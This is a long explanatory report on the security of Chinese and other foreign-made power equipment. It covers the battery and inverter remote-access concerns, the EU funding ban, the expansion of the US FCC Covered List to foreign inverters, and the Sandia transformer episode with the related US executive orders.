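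CATL's answer is more specific than most denials in these disputes, and an inspector could check it by opening a battery cabinet. If the 2025 Reuters report of cellular radios in batteries is accurate, the same inspection would be worth doing on other suppliers' batteries. Reuters did not link the radios to any named battery maker, so its report is not evidence against CATL.

Early in 2024, less than a year after the opening ceremony, Duke decided to take the batteries out of service permanently. It would replace them with equipment from an American or allied supplier and stop specifying CATL batteries for its civilian projects by 2027. A Reuters report published by Battery Industry attributed the decision to pressure from Congress. Duke had not changed its public assessment of the equipment. Choosing another supplier as a precaution is easy to defend for a battery on a military base, but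 harder to justify for civilian projects on the public evidence, since nobody had shown that CATL could access the batteries.

### How much solar power an attacker would have to switch off

The fear in Europe is that thousands of inverters could switch off together. Chinese manufacturers have supplied the inverters for more than 220 gigawatts (GW) of Europe's solar capacity, DW reported. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, and ESMC has compared the Chinese-supplied fleet to more than 200 nuclear power plants. The comparison is misleading because solar capacity means output in full sun, while a reactor can run day and night. If the fleet is producing 30 percent of its 220 GW capacity, it is delivering 66 GW.

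Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When power plants suddenly drop out, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe, begins to fall. Operators keep reserves that respond automatically within seconds, mostly power plants and batteries that can raise their output. Continental Europe's grid is designed to absorb a sudden loss of 3 GW this way. An attacker would need to switch off about 4.5 percent of the 66 GW to cause a loss of that size.

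A 2025 report by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's main trade association, warned that an attack on 3 GW could have "significant implications" for the power system. Podewils put the amount needed for major disruption at roughly 10 GW, which is about 15 percent of the 66 GW. The required share depends heavily on the weather and the time of day:

| Share of the 220 GW producing | Output | Share needed to lose 3 GW | Share needed to lose 10 GW |
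|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (dull day) | 22 GW | 14% | 45% |
| 30% | 66 GW | 5% | 15% |
| 60% (bright midday) | 132 GW | 2% | 8% |

At night an attacker could not remove any solar output, although the inverters of batteries would still be running.

These percentages assume that the attacker can control the chosen inverters at the same moment, which is the hardest part of the plan. The 220 GW is spread over several manufacturers with different software and servers. If one of them supplied a quarter of the fleet, its inverters would be producing 16.5 GW in the middle case. An attacker with access to that company alone would need to switch off 18 percent of this output to reach 3 GW and 61 percent to reach 10 GW. The manufacturer itself could plausibly do this if most of its inverters are online and accept its commands. An outsider who broke into a few hundred home systems would control far less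 than 3 GW.

The calculation also treats Europe as one grid and assumes that the full reserve is available. Some of the 220 GW is in countries such as Britain that are outside the continental grid. If operators had already used part of the reserve to cover a failed power plant, a smaller attack could be enough. Losing 2 GW in one region could also overload the lines that bring in replacement power. Changing inverters' settings could destabilize the voltage. This happened for other reasons when Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, and investigators found no sign of a cyberattack.

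Losing more than 3 GW would not necessarily black out the continent, because automatic systems would disconnect some customers to protect the rest if the frequency fell far enough. The loss would be serious, but operators could restore supply fairly quickly if the inverters had only switched off and could restart. A firmware update that made the inverters unusable would be worse, since technicians might have to visit hundreds of thousands of sites.

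The arithmetic supports the claim that a large manufacturer could probably cause a major disturbance in Europe on a sunny day. A leading European manufacturer told PV Tech that inverter companies across the industry "could switch off the grid if they want to." A manufacturer could do this through ordinary update and control channels, without any undocumented device. According to DW, there is no known case of anyone using Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

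### The European Commission's funding ban

In response to the Reuters story, ESMC asked the European Commission to examine the risk of sabotage and spying by inverter manufacturers. The EU already had general cybersecurity rules that covered parts of the problem, including NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act for connected products and a code for electricity networks. But these rules were not designed to exclude suppliers because of their home country.

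In interim guidance adopted in April 2026, the European Commission barred EU-funded energy projects from using certain Chinese-made inverters, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). Restricting funding was faster than passing new legislation. The ban covers inverters from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for solar, wind and storage projects, though of these countries only China exports many inverters. It also applies to funding from the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. It does not affect inverters already installed or purchases that national governments pay for themselves.

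Projects already under way received a transition period. Banks had until May 15 to tell the Commission about those using Chinese inverters, and the Commission was to decide by November 1 which were too far along to change suppliers, according to The Star's *Brussels bans Chinese inverters from EU-funded power projects* (2026). Euronews (2026) reported that new contracts are to include the full restrictions from April 2027, with limited exceptions on political or security grounds.

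China's commerce ministry warned that the ban could damage trade and Europe's energy transition. The solar industry group SolarPower Europe said that the Commission had not explained the ban's reasons and scope in writing, and that this was causing delays and "deep uncertainty", according to PV Tech's *EU’s Chinese inverter ban causing ‘deep uncertainty’ with lack of clarity*. The objection is fair because investors plan solar farms years ahead. A written justification would also have let outsiders see whether the Commission had evidence beyond the general argument about remote access.

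At a closed meeting in June, financiers and manufacturers discussed whether other suppliers could replace the Chinese ones. The European Investment Bank had warned that a strict ban would force it to abandon many projects, according to *EU's phase-out of China-made inverters gets a reality check* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In September the Commission still refused to postpone the November 1 deadline, Euronews reported in *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026).

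The list of four countries may not last. Later that month, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) described a draft that would judge each company separately. EU governments have since moved in the same direction on CSA2. By late November, Brussels was discussing limits on Chinese battery cells as well as inverters, according to *Chinesische Wechselrichter und Batteriezellen* (2026).

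### What switching suppliers would cost

Europe is better placed to replace Chinese inverters than Chinese solar panels. In 2025 its factories could make about 95 GW of inverters a year, slightly more than the 90 GW European customers bought, according to the IEA. It could make only 10 GW of solar cells a year. But the inverter factories do not always make the models customers want, retooling them would take time, and they export part of their output. Participants in the June meeting added that Chinese inverters generally work better with Chinese panels, and that buyers would need to replace the services and guarantees that come with them.

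The inverters would cost much more, but they are a small part of a solar project's price. For large solar farms, the IEA estimated a premium of about $13 per kilowatt, or 75 percent, which would add just under 2 percent to total project costs of around $760 per kilowatt. For small rooftop systems, the increase would be 3 to 4 percent with the most common type of inverter, and around 20 percent with hybrid inverters, which also manage a battery, or microinverters, which serve one or two panels each. ESMC cited similar figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for large projects and small rooftop ones, but did not include the higher estimate for hybrids and microinverters.

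Delays may cost more than the hardware. An EU-wide ban would affect at least 14 GW of new solar capacity, more than a fifth of the EU's annual installations, according to Reuters' *EU curbs Chinese inverters risk slowing solar rollout over security fears*. Many of those projects would presumably go ahead with other inverters, but Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to prevent some installations altogether, reducing its forecast for solar and storage in central and eastern Europe by at least 5 percent through 2030, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*.

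The ban also leaves most of the existing risk in place because it doesn't cover the 220 GW of inverters already installed. The IEA expects it to miss most new rooftop systems too, and these tend to have weaker protection than large solar farms. Replacing the installed inverters would cost at least $6.6 billion in hardware, based on the European price of about $30 per kilowatt that the IEA's figures imply for large models. The total would be higher because small inverters cost more per kilowatt and electricians would have to install the replacements.

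### Limiting remote access instead of replacing hardware

Lithuania lets owners keep their Chinese inverters as long as suppliers from countries it regards as hostile cannot control them from abroad. The rules have applied since May 2025 to new installations above 100 kilowatts, a threshold that excludes ordinary homes, and since May 2026 to existing installations. The IEA noted that some existing installations would need new equipment to comply.

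This approach applies to equipment already installed, which the Commission's funding ban does not affect. It is practical for a solar farm with staff who can manage a firewall. Households are harder to protect because few owners could run an inverter's software without the manufacturer's cloud service, and cutting the connection would disable many owners' monitoring apps.

In their 2025 report, SolarPower Europe and DNV proposed requiring companies that control large numbers of rooftop inverters through the cloud to do so from within the EU or from a country with equivalent security. Chinese inverters could stay in place, but commands to them would pass through servers under European supervision. India introduced a related rule in 2025 that allows inverters in government-subsidized rooftop systems to send data only to servers in India.

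Routing control through European servers would cost far less than replacing the hardware, and it could block a direct order from China to switch off a million inverters. How well it worked would depend on who ran the servers. A Chinese manufacturer could rent space in a Frankfurt data center and still give the passwords to its engineers in China. A rule requiring European servers would therefore also need to give the passwords and the power to approve commands to a company that the Chinese government cannot compel.

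Firmware is a harder problem, since the manufacturer would still write it. A European operator could test each update and release it gradually, for example to no more than 1 GW of inverters a day. The operator would notice if an update broke inverters immediately and stop the release, but an update with a hidden timer could spread for months before every inverter switched off at the same moment. An undocumented cellular radio would also bypass the European servers, so the proposal would still require hardware inspections like those the American laboratories carried out.

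Critics of bans argue that governments are paying too much attention to where inverters come from. *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (pv magazine, 2026) pointed out that attackers choose the weakest route, and that an inverter's origin becomes irrelevant once they have entered a plant's control system. It recommended better detection of intruders and better records of network activity. These measures would help against criminals and foreign hackers, whatever the inverter's brand, but would do less against a manufacturer. A harmful update from the manufacturer would arrive through the same channel as its useful ones, so a monitoring system would have little reason to flag it. Independent control of the update channel addresses that danger more directly than a ban limited to new EU-funded projects, and it could also cover inverters already on European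 roofs, which will stay there for years.

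## The US Covered List and its spread from named firms to whole product classes

On July 28, 2026, the United States barred new models of foreign-made inverters from its market by adding them to the FCC's Covered List of security risks. The list began in 2021 with five Chinese companies. It now also covers several classes of product made anywhere outside the United States, even by American companies or in allied countries.

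### How a listing becomes an import ban

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 requires the FCC to keep the list but does not let it choose the entries (FCC, 2026). Another government body must first make a national security determination, a formal finding that particular equipment poses an unacceptable risk to the country or its people. Congress can make one in a statute, and the Commerce Department can make one under its powers over the technology supply chain. A national security agency, such as the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Department of Defense), or a group of executive agencies with the relevant expertise can also make one. The FCC must then list the equipment.

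The FCC enforces the list through equipment authorization, the approval that most devices emitting radio-frequency energy need before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States. Its original purpose was to prevent radio interference. Almost all electronics emit some radio energy, even without an antenna, so this telecom regulator also controls the sale of solar equipment. Applicants must certify that their product is not on the list, and the FCC must refuse any product that is. A listed product generally cannot enter the American market without a special exemption, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

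Existing models normally stay on sale because their FCC authorizations do not expire. A Chinese factory can keep shipping an approved inverter for years, but the FCC would refuse an almost identical model submitted the day after the listing.

### From named companies to places of production

| Date | What the FCC did |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Listed Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua |
| November 2022 | Stopped authorizing new models of listed equipment |
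| December 2025 | Listed foreign-made drones and their critical components |
| March 2026 | Listed foreign-made consumer routers |
| June 2026 | Banned the import and sale of older approved models from companies listed by 2024 |
| July 2026 | Refused new devices with certain components from listed companies; listed foreign-made inverters and mobile robots |

Congress had named the first five companies in a 2018 defense law. The list covered all telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE. It covered products from the radio maker Hytera and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua only for certain uses, such as public safety or guarding government buildings and critical infrastructure. The companies could still sell new models after the first listings. In November 2021, Congress ordered the FCC to stop this, and the FCC issued the rules a year later.

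Hikvision and Dahua sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld most of the rules but found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure "unjustifiably broad". The ruling helped the companies little, because they needed an FCC-approved compliance plan to sell new models for other uses, and the agency approved none while the definition was unsettled. It did not adopt a new definition until July 2026.

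Until 2025, every entry named particular companies, including the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky and several Chinese phone carriers. The drone listing of December 22, 2025, was the first to depend on where a product was made. In January 2026 the government exempted drones that the Pentagon had already cleared and those with enough American content, and it later exempted toy drones.

The router determination cited hacking campaigns, including Salt Typhoon, that had exploited weaknesses in consumer routers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). Where a router is made is a poor guide to whether it has such weaknesses, and many of the affected routers were American brands. In April, Netgear and Amazon obtained exemptions for routers they make abroad.

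In June the FCC returned to the named companies, some of whose older models, authorized before November 2022, were still on sale. The think tank FDD (2026) called this a loophole and told the FCC that the older products were often "functionally identical" to newer ones the agency refused to authorize. The FCC agreed and banned the import and sale of the older models. Small American dealers objected. One security installer reported $28,000 of unsold Hikvision stock and said Hikvision products accounted for all its revenue. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) answered that such losses did not outweigh the security risk, which no commenter had disputed. The ban took effect on July 16, according to *United States*, a notice from CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. Owners may keep using their equipment, and Hikvision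 may still sell approved cameras for uses the list does not cover.

The July rule on components closed another gap. Previously, a listed company could sell a processor to another manufacturer for use in that manufacturer's own-brand products. The FCC now refuses a device containing "logic-bearing" hardware (roughly, chips and modules that process data) from a listed company if it would have refused the whole device from that company. The rule applies only to parts from named companies, not to all foreign parts.

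### The case against foreign-made inverters

A group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its determination on inverters on July 27. The agencies said that dependence on foreign factories could disrupt the economy and sectors important to national security, and that the inverters' remote connections could endanger critical infrastructure. Foreign companies might "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data", according to a passage the FCC quoted in its notice.

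The lawyer Martin (2026) reported in *Foreign Inverter Ban* that part of the agencies' reasoning was that foreign manufacturers, particularly in China, might be able to cut off solar plants or make them push extra power into the grid. Either could upset the local voltage, damage equipment and possibly cause an outage.

This claim concerns ordinary remote access and does not depend on hidden radios. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House Republicans, nonetheless linked the ban to the reports of undisclosed communication devices (Republican Study Committee). The agencies' argument was sounder, because Deye's shutdown of inverters in 2024 had shown that a manufacturer can disable equipment through its normal channels, while the evidence for malicious radios had weakened.

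The evidence for dependence was less careful. The determination said that American-headquartered companies supplied only 7 percent of the country's inverter shipments in 2020. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (2026) pointed out that companies have built more factories in the United States since then. PV Tech expected these factories to reach a capacity of 40 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026, still less than that year's large solar farms would need. The 7 percent figure also classifies inverters by where the company has its headquarters, while the ban depends on where the inverters are made. Inverters that an American company made in Mexico counted toward the 7 percent, but the ban covers them.

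Under the July listing, an inverter counted as foreign-produced unless its maker built it in the United States and American parts made up more than 65 percent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Share of cost is an odd test for a security rule, because the parts that provide remote access are cheap. An American factory could put a $20 Chinese communication module in an inverter with $1,000 worth of parts and still pass. The component rule would prevent this only for some parts from listed companies, and most Chinese electronics makers are not listed.

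### An exemption for companies that move production

Manufacturers have until January 1, 2028 to ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a Conditional Approval, which takes a product off the list. The application must disclose the company's owners, any foreign government influence, the origin of every component, and who owns the software and its updates.

The company must also present a plan, with dates, to start or expand manufacturing in the United States. Under the guidance, the plan should give planned spending over one to five years, expected hiring and the floor area of new facilities. Approved companies then report their progress every quarter, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted. The FCC told Martin that approvals would probably last 18 to 24 months, though some drones had received open-ended ones.

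Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found no way to qualify on security alone. The guidance does not let a company use a code audit, an independent firmware test or any other means to prove that outsiders cannot manipulate its device. A German company with excellent security but no plans for an American factory would have little to offer. The disclosures have some security value, since officials could refuse a company whose updates come from China. But officials have published no standard for an acceptable update system, and their decisions are discretionary and final.

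### What changed on August 20

The July definition covered inverters containing parts for remote communication through "WiFi, cellular, Bluetooth, or other similar connection". Large solar farms often connect their inverters by cable, and Stoel Rives thought the ban might not apply to inverters with only a wired connection. Martin asked the FCC, which did not know and passed the question to the Department of War.

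The department answered with a second determination, which the FCC adopted on August 20. In it, the department said that "similar connection" had always included wired connections such as Ethernet. It also extended the ban to inverters that can accept a communication part, even if the factory has not installed one, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) explained.

Other parts of the revision narrowed the ban, which now covers only inverters designed to run alongside the utility grid and sometimes feed power into it. The FCC also stopped treating inverters as foreign-produced if they are eligible for the federal 45X tax credit for making energy equipment in the United States, so they no longer have to meet the 65 percent rule. Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) describes the revised ban as covering fewer inverters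 but applying tighter rules to those that remain.

Suppose a Chinese factory makes a rooftop inverter with Wi-Fi, which the FCC authorized in 2024. The July listing let the company keep importing it and owners keep using it, and the August revision did not change that. But if a supplier discontinues a chip and the factory substitutes another, the change generally requires an authorization that a listed product cannot get. Approved models will therefore tend to disappear from the market as their parts become obsolete. The FCC could delay this with waivers. It has already granted one-year waivers for limited hardware changes to consumer routers because of parts shortages.

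The factory's next model, ready for authorization that August, has an Ethernet port and no Wi-Fi. Under the July wording its lawyers could have argued that the ban did not apply. After August 20 they could not, and replacing the port with an empty slot for a communication card would not help either. The company now needs a Conditional Approval or a factory in the United States. Other new models fare differently:

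| New model | July 28 definition | August 20 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made, feeds the grid, has Wi-Fi | Banned | Banned |
| Foreign-made, feeds the grid, has only Ethernet | Unclear | Banned |
| Foreign-made, feeds the grid, has an empty slot for a communication card | Probably allowed | Banned |
| Foreign-made, cannot connect to the grid, has Wi-Fi | Banned | Allowed |
| American-made with 50 percent American parts, eligible for 45X | Banned | Allowed |

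The last row may still allow inverters from Chinese companies. The FCC said that the nationality of an inverter's maker is irrelevant, but the tax law denies the credit to certain Chinese-controlled companies and to products made with their material assistance. projectfinance.law's *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban* found it unclear whether those restrictions would determine which inverters are eligible. If they do not, inverters from a Chinese-owned factory in Texas might qualify.

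The exemption for off-grid inverters rests on the Department of War's view that their failure has only "local impacts", which the owner can usually manage. This is reasonable for a remote cabin but less reassuring for a large data center, whose backup power system may contain inverters that never feed the grid. Their failure would do little harm to the grid but could shut down the data center's computers.

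### Security updates for listed equipment

The FCC's rules nearly cut off security updates for equipment already in use. In October 2025 the agency barred manufacturers from using its simplified procedures to modify listed equipment, and it counts software updates as modifications. Once it began listing whole product classes, the rule applied to millions of devices it had already approved. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* described growing concern that manufacturers would be unable to send even basic security patches.

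The FCC responded by issuing waivers for drones in January 2026, a month after listing them, and for routers on the day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) adds a waiver for inverters. Until at least January 1, 2029, manufacturers may send software and firmware updates that fix vulnerabilities or keep approved models working. In July the agency also asked for comments on changing its permanent rules to allow basic updates to listed equipment.

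The critics were right about the rule, but the waivers have prevented the harm for now. The waivers are a weak long-term solution because many inverters installed today will need patches well after 2029. Buyers cannot be sure that the FCC will extend the waivers, and a manufacturer has less reason to maintain software for a market closed to its new products.

By allowing software updates, the waiver also preserves the access that the determination describes as dangerous. The FCC generally requires no filing for minor software changes. Ending the updates would be worse because it would leave known flaws open to hackers. Independent testing of updates would reduce both risks, but neither the listing nor the waiver requires it.

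### The inverters already in use

The website Electrek correctly complained that the ban does not affect the millions of inverters already installed and requires no security features in new ones. Equipment authorization governs import and sale, so a listing does not let the FCC directly force a homeowner to disconnect an inverter. The listing also does not affect purchases by federal agencies, although other laws may restrict them.

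The FCC could also end sales of foreign inverters it has already approved, using the procedure it applied to older Huawei and Hikvision models. It would have to publish its reasons and accept comments for at least 30 days. Owners could still keep the inverters they had. Removing installed inverters would probably require a new law and a great deal of money, as removing Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers' networks did.

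Because approved models remain on sale, the number of foreign-made inverters on the American grid can keep growing. The ban therefore offers weak protection for the next few years. St. John, in *Trump admin bans ‘new’ foreign-made inverters. What does that mean?*, warned that it could obstruct gigawatts of planned solar, wind and battery projects. Developers can avoid much of that disruption while approved models remain available, but would face it later if those models became obsolete before American factories could replace them.

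### The argument over industrial policy

When the FCC listed routers, the National Law Review (2026) observed that the ban also served the Trump administration's goal of bringing manufacturing back to the United States, which is not usually the FCC's business. The inverter listing supports this criticism more strongly, because it covers allied countries as well as China and its exemption process requires an investment plan but no security test. In August the Department of War removed some inverters from a list of national security threats because they qualified for a manufacturing tax credit, although the devices themselves had not changed.

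The trade lawyer Peter Jeydel argued that the FCC's recent actions put in doubt the purpose and future of the Commerce Department office that restricts technology linked to foreign adversaries (Jeydel, in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*). The House Republicans who wanted action on Chinese inverters had originally asked Commerce to take it. Rules from that office could have named China and spared allied manufacturers.

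The FCC says the law requires it to list whatever the security agencies tell it to. That is a good defense of the FCC but not of the policy, since the White House convened the group that made the determination. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has also defended the policy itself. He welcomed the inverter determination as a way to "secure America's critical supply chains" and said at a September 30 press conference that the listing process was "working exceptionally well" (Neenan, 2026, *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*).

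Carr has a point about supply, since a country that cannot make its own inverters is exposed if a foreign government stops exports, and building factories is a reasonable response. But buying from German or Japanese factories would also reduce dependence on China, and the ban treats them the same as Chinese ones. Martin found it ironic that officials justified banning foreign inverters as a way to prevent a "disruption of the supply of power inverters". A narrower rule could have barred Chinese-controlled inverters at once, given allied companies more time, and required every manufacturer to let owners block remote access.

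The Chinese embassy had earlier complained that Washington was stretching the concept of national security. That complaint fits a ban on all foreign inverters better than it fit the measures against Huawei. The ban's neutral wording may make it harder for Beijing to allege discrimination, even though Morrison Foerster wrote that the recent listings are widely understood to target Chinese products.

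Chinese companies have had more effect in court. Hikvision is challenging the FCC's October 2025 rules, which created the procedure for ending sales of approved equipment. The case was still pending when the FCC first used that procedure in June. If Hikvision wins, the agency could lose its main way of taking older models, including any approved foreign inverters, off the market.

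## Transformers and other equipment on the US high-voltage grid

On August 26, 2026, a month after the FCC barred new models of foreign-made inverters, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment on the bulk-power system, which includes power plants, high-voltage lines and their controls but not local distribution. Trump had signed a similar order in May 2020, several months after the Energy Department sent a Chinese-built transformer to a national laboratory for examination. The department has never published the laboratory's findings.

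### How a transformer works and where its electronics are

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. In the simplest design, two coils of copper wire surround a steel core. Current in the first coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, its voltage is ten times as high. Power plants use transformers to raise the voltage before sending electricity over long distances, because carrying the same power at a higher voltage takes less current, which wastes less energy as heat. Other transformers lower the voltage again near homes and businesses.

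Security planners worry most about the roughly 2,000 American transformers that handle 345 kilovolts (kV) or more, according to *China and America's 400-ton electric albatross* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019). These transformers often contain several hundred tons of steel, copper and aluminum, and utilities cannot easily replace them.

The core and coils contain no electronics. A product manager at ABB, the Swiss company that also supplies crane controls, told Sobczak and Behr that where these parts were made was not a real concern. The concern was the equipment attached to them. A tap changer adjusts the voltage by changing the number of coil turns in use. Sensors measure the load, the temperature and the level of the insulating oil, and some temperature gauges start the cooling fans. A monitoring unit collects the readings and may send them to the utility or the manufacturer.

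An intruder who controlled the cooling could, at least in theory, make a transformer overheat. A false alarm could lead a utility to take a working transformer out of service. Andrew Ginter of Waterfall Security Solutions said that an attacker might also use a tampered monitor to take over other computers in the substation (Behr and Vasquez, 2020, *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector*). This may be the greater danger, because those computers can include the protective relays that control when circuit breakers disconnect a line.

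Culler, Stolworthy and colleagues (2025) noted in *Securing the Modern Grid*, a report for the Energy Department, that large transformers increasingly contain processors, networked sensors and control software. But they called the worst attack scenarios for digital grid equipment "largely theoretical", since researchers had tested most of them only in laboratories. A remote attack that destroys a transformer is therefore unlikely on present evidence, but the damage could last for years if the utility had no spare.

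### The transformer that went to Sandia

In September 2017 the Western Area Power Administration (WAPA), an Energy Department agency that sells electricity, ordered a transformer from the Chinese manufacturer Jiangsu Huapeng Transformer (JSHP). The 250-ton machine cost nearly $3 million and was meant for a substation in Ault, Colorado, according to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer*. JSHP shipped it from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. Before the ship docked, WAPA told JSHP to cancel delivery and installation and declined the warranty that almost every buyer of such equipment requires. WAPA then took the transformer to Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department research center in New Mexico.

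In September 2019 WAPA signed a $6.1 million contract for a replacement transformer for Ault and two pieces of equipment for other sites. Public records list Croatia as the place of performance. WAPA was willing to give up the warranty and pay for a second transformer, which suggests that officials took their suspicion seriously. They were already suspicious before anyone at Sandia could have examined the original transformer.

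The Wall Street Journal revealed the diversion in May 2020 and described it as a seizure. Others told Behr and Vasquez that the diversion was not a seizure, because the buyer was itself part of the Energy Department. Jim Cai, JSHP's North American representative, also rejected the word, saying WAPA had paid in full and could use the transformer as it wished. He said none of the more than 7,000 large units the company had delivered worldwide had had a cybersecurity incident.

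According to the Journal, officials suspected a monitor that detects deterioration in the insulating oil. But most of the transformer's digital controls came from American companies, and Cai said its electronic accessories were American and British, as WAPA had specified. The monitor may therefore not have been a Chinese product, although workers at the Chinese factory could have altered it before shipment.

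Two people have publicly claimed that investigators found something. The first, control-systems expert Joe Weiss, wrote in a blog post on May 11, 2020, that acceptance testing at a utility's site had revealed "hardware backdoors" in a Chinese transformer. He linked this to Trump's order that month but gave no source. *ICS Defense Use Case (DUC) # 7* (Conway, Lee and Shearer, 2020), a paper from the security training organization SANS, gave the claim a credibility score of 0, which means "cannot be determined" on its scale.

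Weiss's story also doesn't fit the known dates well. WAPA canceled the delivery to its Ault substation before the ship arrived, so nobody could have found the backdoors while testing that transformer there. He might have meant another transformer, but *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today*, an article on Control Global, the trade site that published his post, says the backdoors were in the unit delivered to WAPA in 2019.

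The second claim came from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council. In a July 2021 interview, he said that after the transformer reached the laboratory, they "found hardware" that let "somebody in China" switch it off. Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, quoted the interview in a complaint to federal energy regulators (Mabee (2021), in *Complaint and Petition*).

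Saddler's job could have given him access to the laboratory's findings, so his statement deserves more weight than an unsourced blog post. But he appears to have been repeating what others had found, and the quoted passage does not identify the hardware or explain how it worked. Circuit breakers elsewhere in the substation disconnect a transformer, which has no simple off switch. A tampered monitor might open those breakers by sending a false alarm. This is a guess, though it would match both Saddler's words and the Journal's report about the oil monitor. No government document has confirmed any of this.

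The government's later conduct does not fit well with the most alarming version. JSHP had delivered more than 100 transformers in the United States and Canada, and if officials had found a remote switch in one, they would have had strong reason to warn the owners of the others. In May 2020, some industry officials told Behr and Vasquez that federal leaders had raised no alarm with the major power companies. American imports of large Chinese transformers rose from 34 in 2019 to 66 in 2020, according to trade figures in Mabee's complaint. Officials may have given secret warnings, or the suspect part may have been unique to this unit.

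WAPA's chief executive told Vice that details of the transformer's fate were critical infrastructure information, which the Energy Department can withhold from the public. The department has not said which parts Sandia examined, how the laboratory tested them or what it concluded. The episode still influences policy. *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026) cites the examination as a sign of how vulnerable energy infrastructure is, but without the results, the examination shows only that officials were worried.

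Conway and colleagues also doubted that a hostile state would choose to hide an attack device in a transformer. They argued that attackers make mistakes and need remote access to correct them, and that discovery would damage the country's exports. The device would need a trigger. A timer might go off when an attack would achieve little, and a signal from outside could be detected. They added that an unexpected part could be a cheap counterfeit supplied by criminals. These are good reasons to expect few such devices, but they apply less well to the remote access that manufacturers openly keep, which can already carry commands.

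### The first order and its withdrawal

Trump signed Executive Order 13920 on May 1, 2020. The order immediately made it illegal to acquire, import or install generating and transmission equipment from companies in any country the United States considered a foreign adversary, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*. But it did not name those countries, as the grid-security blogger Alrich (2020) pointed out, and it left utilities unsure which purchases were illegal.

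The industry's reaction was mixed. Tom Fanning, head of the utility Southern Company, called the order "fantastic" and expected it to give companies more access to secret information about suppliers. Duane Highley, who ran another power company, said utilities had asked the government about threats and been told to "Google it". Both men helped lead the council through which utilities and federal officials share security information, but the government had not consulted the council on the order's text.

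The Energy Department had 150 days to write rules and missed the deadline. In October 2020 it was still reviewing 98 comments, while companies complained that the uncertainty was disrupting their purchasing (Power Magazine's *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security*).

In December 2020 Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette issued a narrower prohibition, which barred utilities that supply critical defense facilities from buying specific equipment from China. President Biden suspended it after taking office in January 2021 and later revoked it, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Biden said the country needed a longer-term plan, and turned to the Defense Production Act, a law for expanding industries important to defense, to increase US production of transformers (T&D World's *Trump blocks some foreign-made grid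 equipment in US, citing national emergency*).

Brouillette's prohibition was easier to follow than the order behind it because it named only China and applied where a power failure could do the most harm to national defense. It was in force too briefly to show whether it would have improved security.

### What the 2026 order covers

The White House published the new order as Executive Order 14420, but its number is now 14421, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (*DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System*, 2026).

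The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* first argues that the growth of data centers, artificial intelligence, advanced manufacturing and defense production has made the country more dependent on electricity and so "magnified the consequences" of an attack. On the likelihood of an attack, rather than the damage it would do, the order asserts that certain foreign actors are "increasingly creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the grid and that foreign equipment "might have digital backdoors". It gives no example of either and does not mention the Sandia transformer. It also warns that a trade dispute could cut off supplies, a danger that does not depend on hidden devices.

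The list of equipment is long. It includes:

- substation transformers, circuit breakers and protective relays
- turbines, large and small generators, and backup generators
- grid-connected inverters and battery storage systems
- uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure
- industrial control systems, including programmable logic controllers, and metering equipment.

The order covers these items when owners use them in substations, control rooms or power stations. Officials may also consider software, remote access and how the maker delivers updates. The order excludes items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns.

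The order covers transmission lines rated at 69 kV or more but not local distribution. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order does not specify whether the 69 kV threshold applies to anything besides lines, such as power stations. The threshold is lower than the 100 kV used by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the grid's reliability standards, so the order may cover some equipment that NERC's rules do not.

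Latitude Media reported that Ben Boucher, an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, initially read the order as reaching no further than the substation transformer, which would exclude most of the power equipment inside a data center. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the order might cover some of a data center's batteries and backup power supplies.

### When the Energy Secretary can bar a purchase

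The order bars a transaction only after the Energy Secretary makes two findings about it, though some accounts describe the order as a ban on foreign equipment. The Secretary must coordinate with the White House budget office and consult the defense, commerce, homeland security and intelligence chiefs.

The first finding must be that the equipment, or a critical component, software or service that goes with it, comes from a supplier that a "Covered Foreign Entity" owns, controls or can direct, or that is under its jurisdiction. Covered Foreign Entities include countries under a US arms embargo, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela among them. Boucher expected China to account for 99.9 percent of the affected imports by value. The Secretary can also add other countries or companies.

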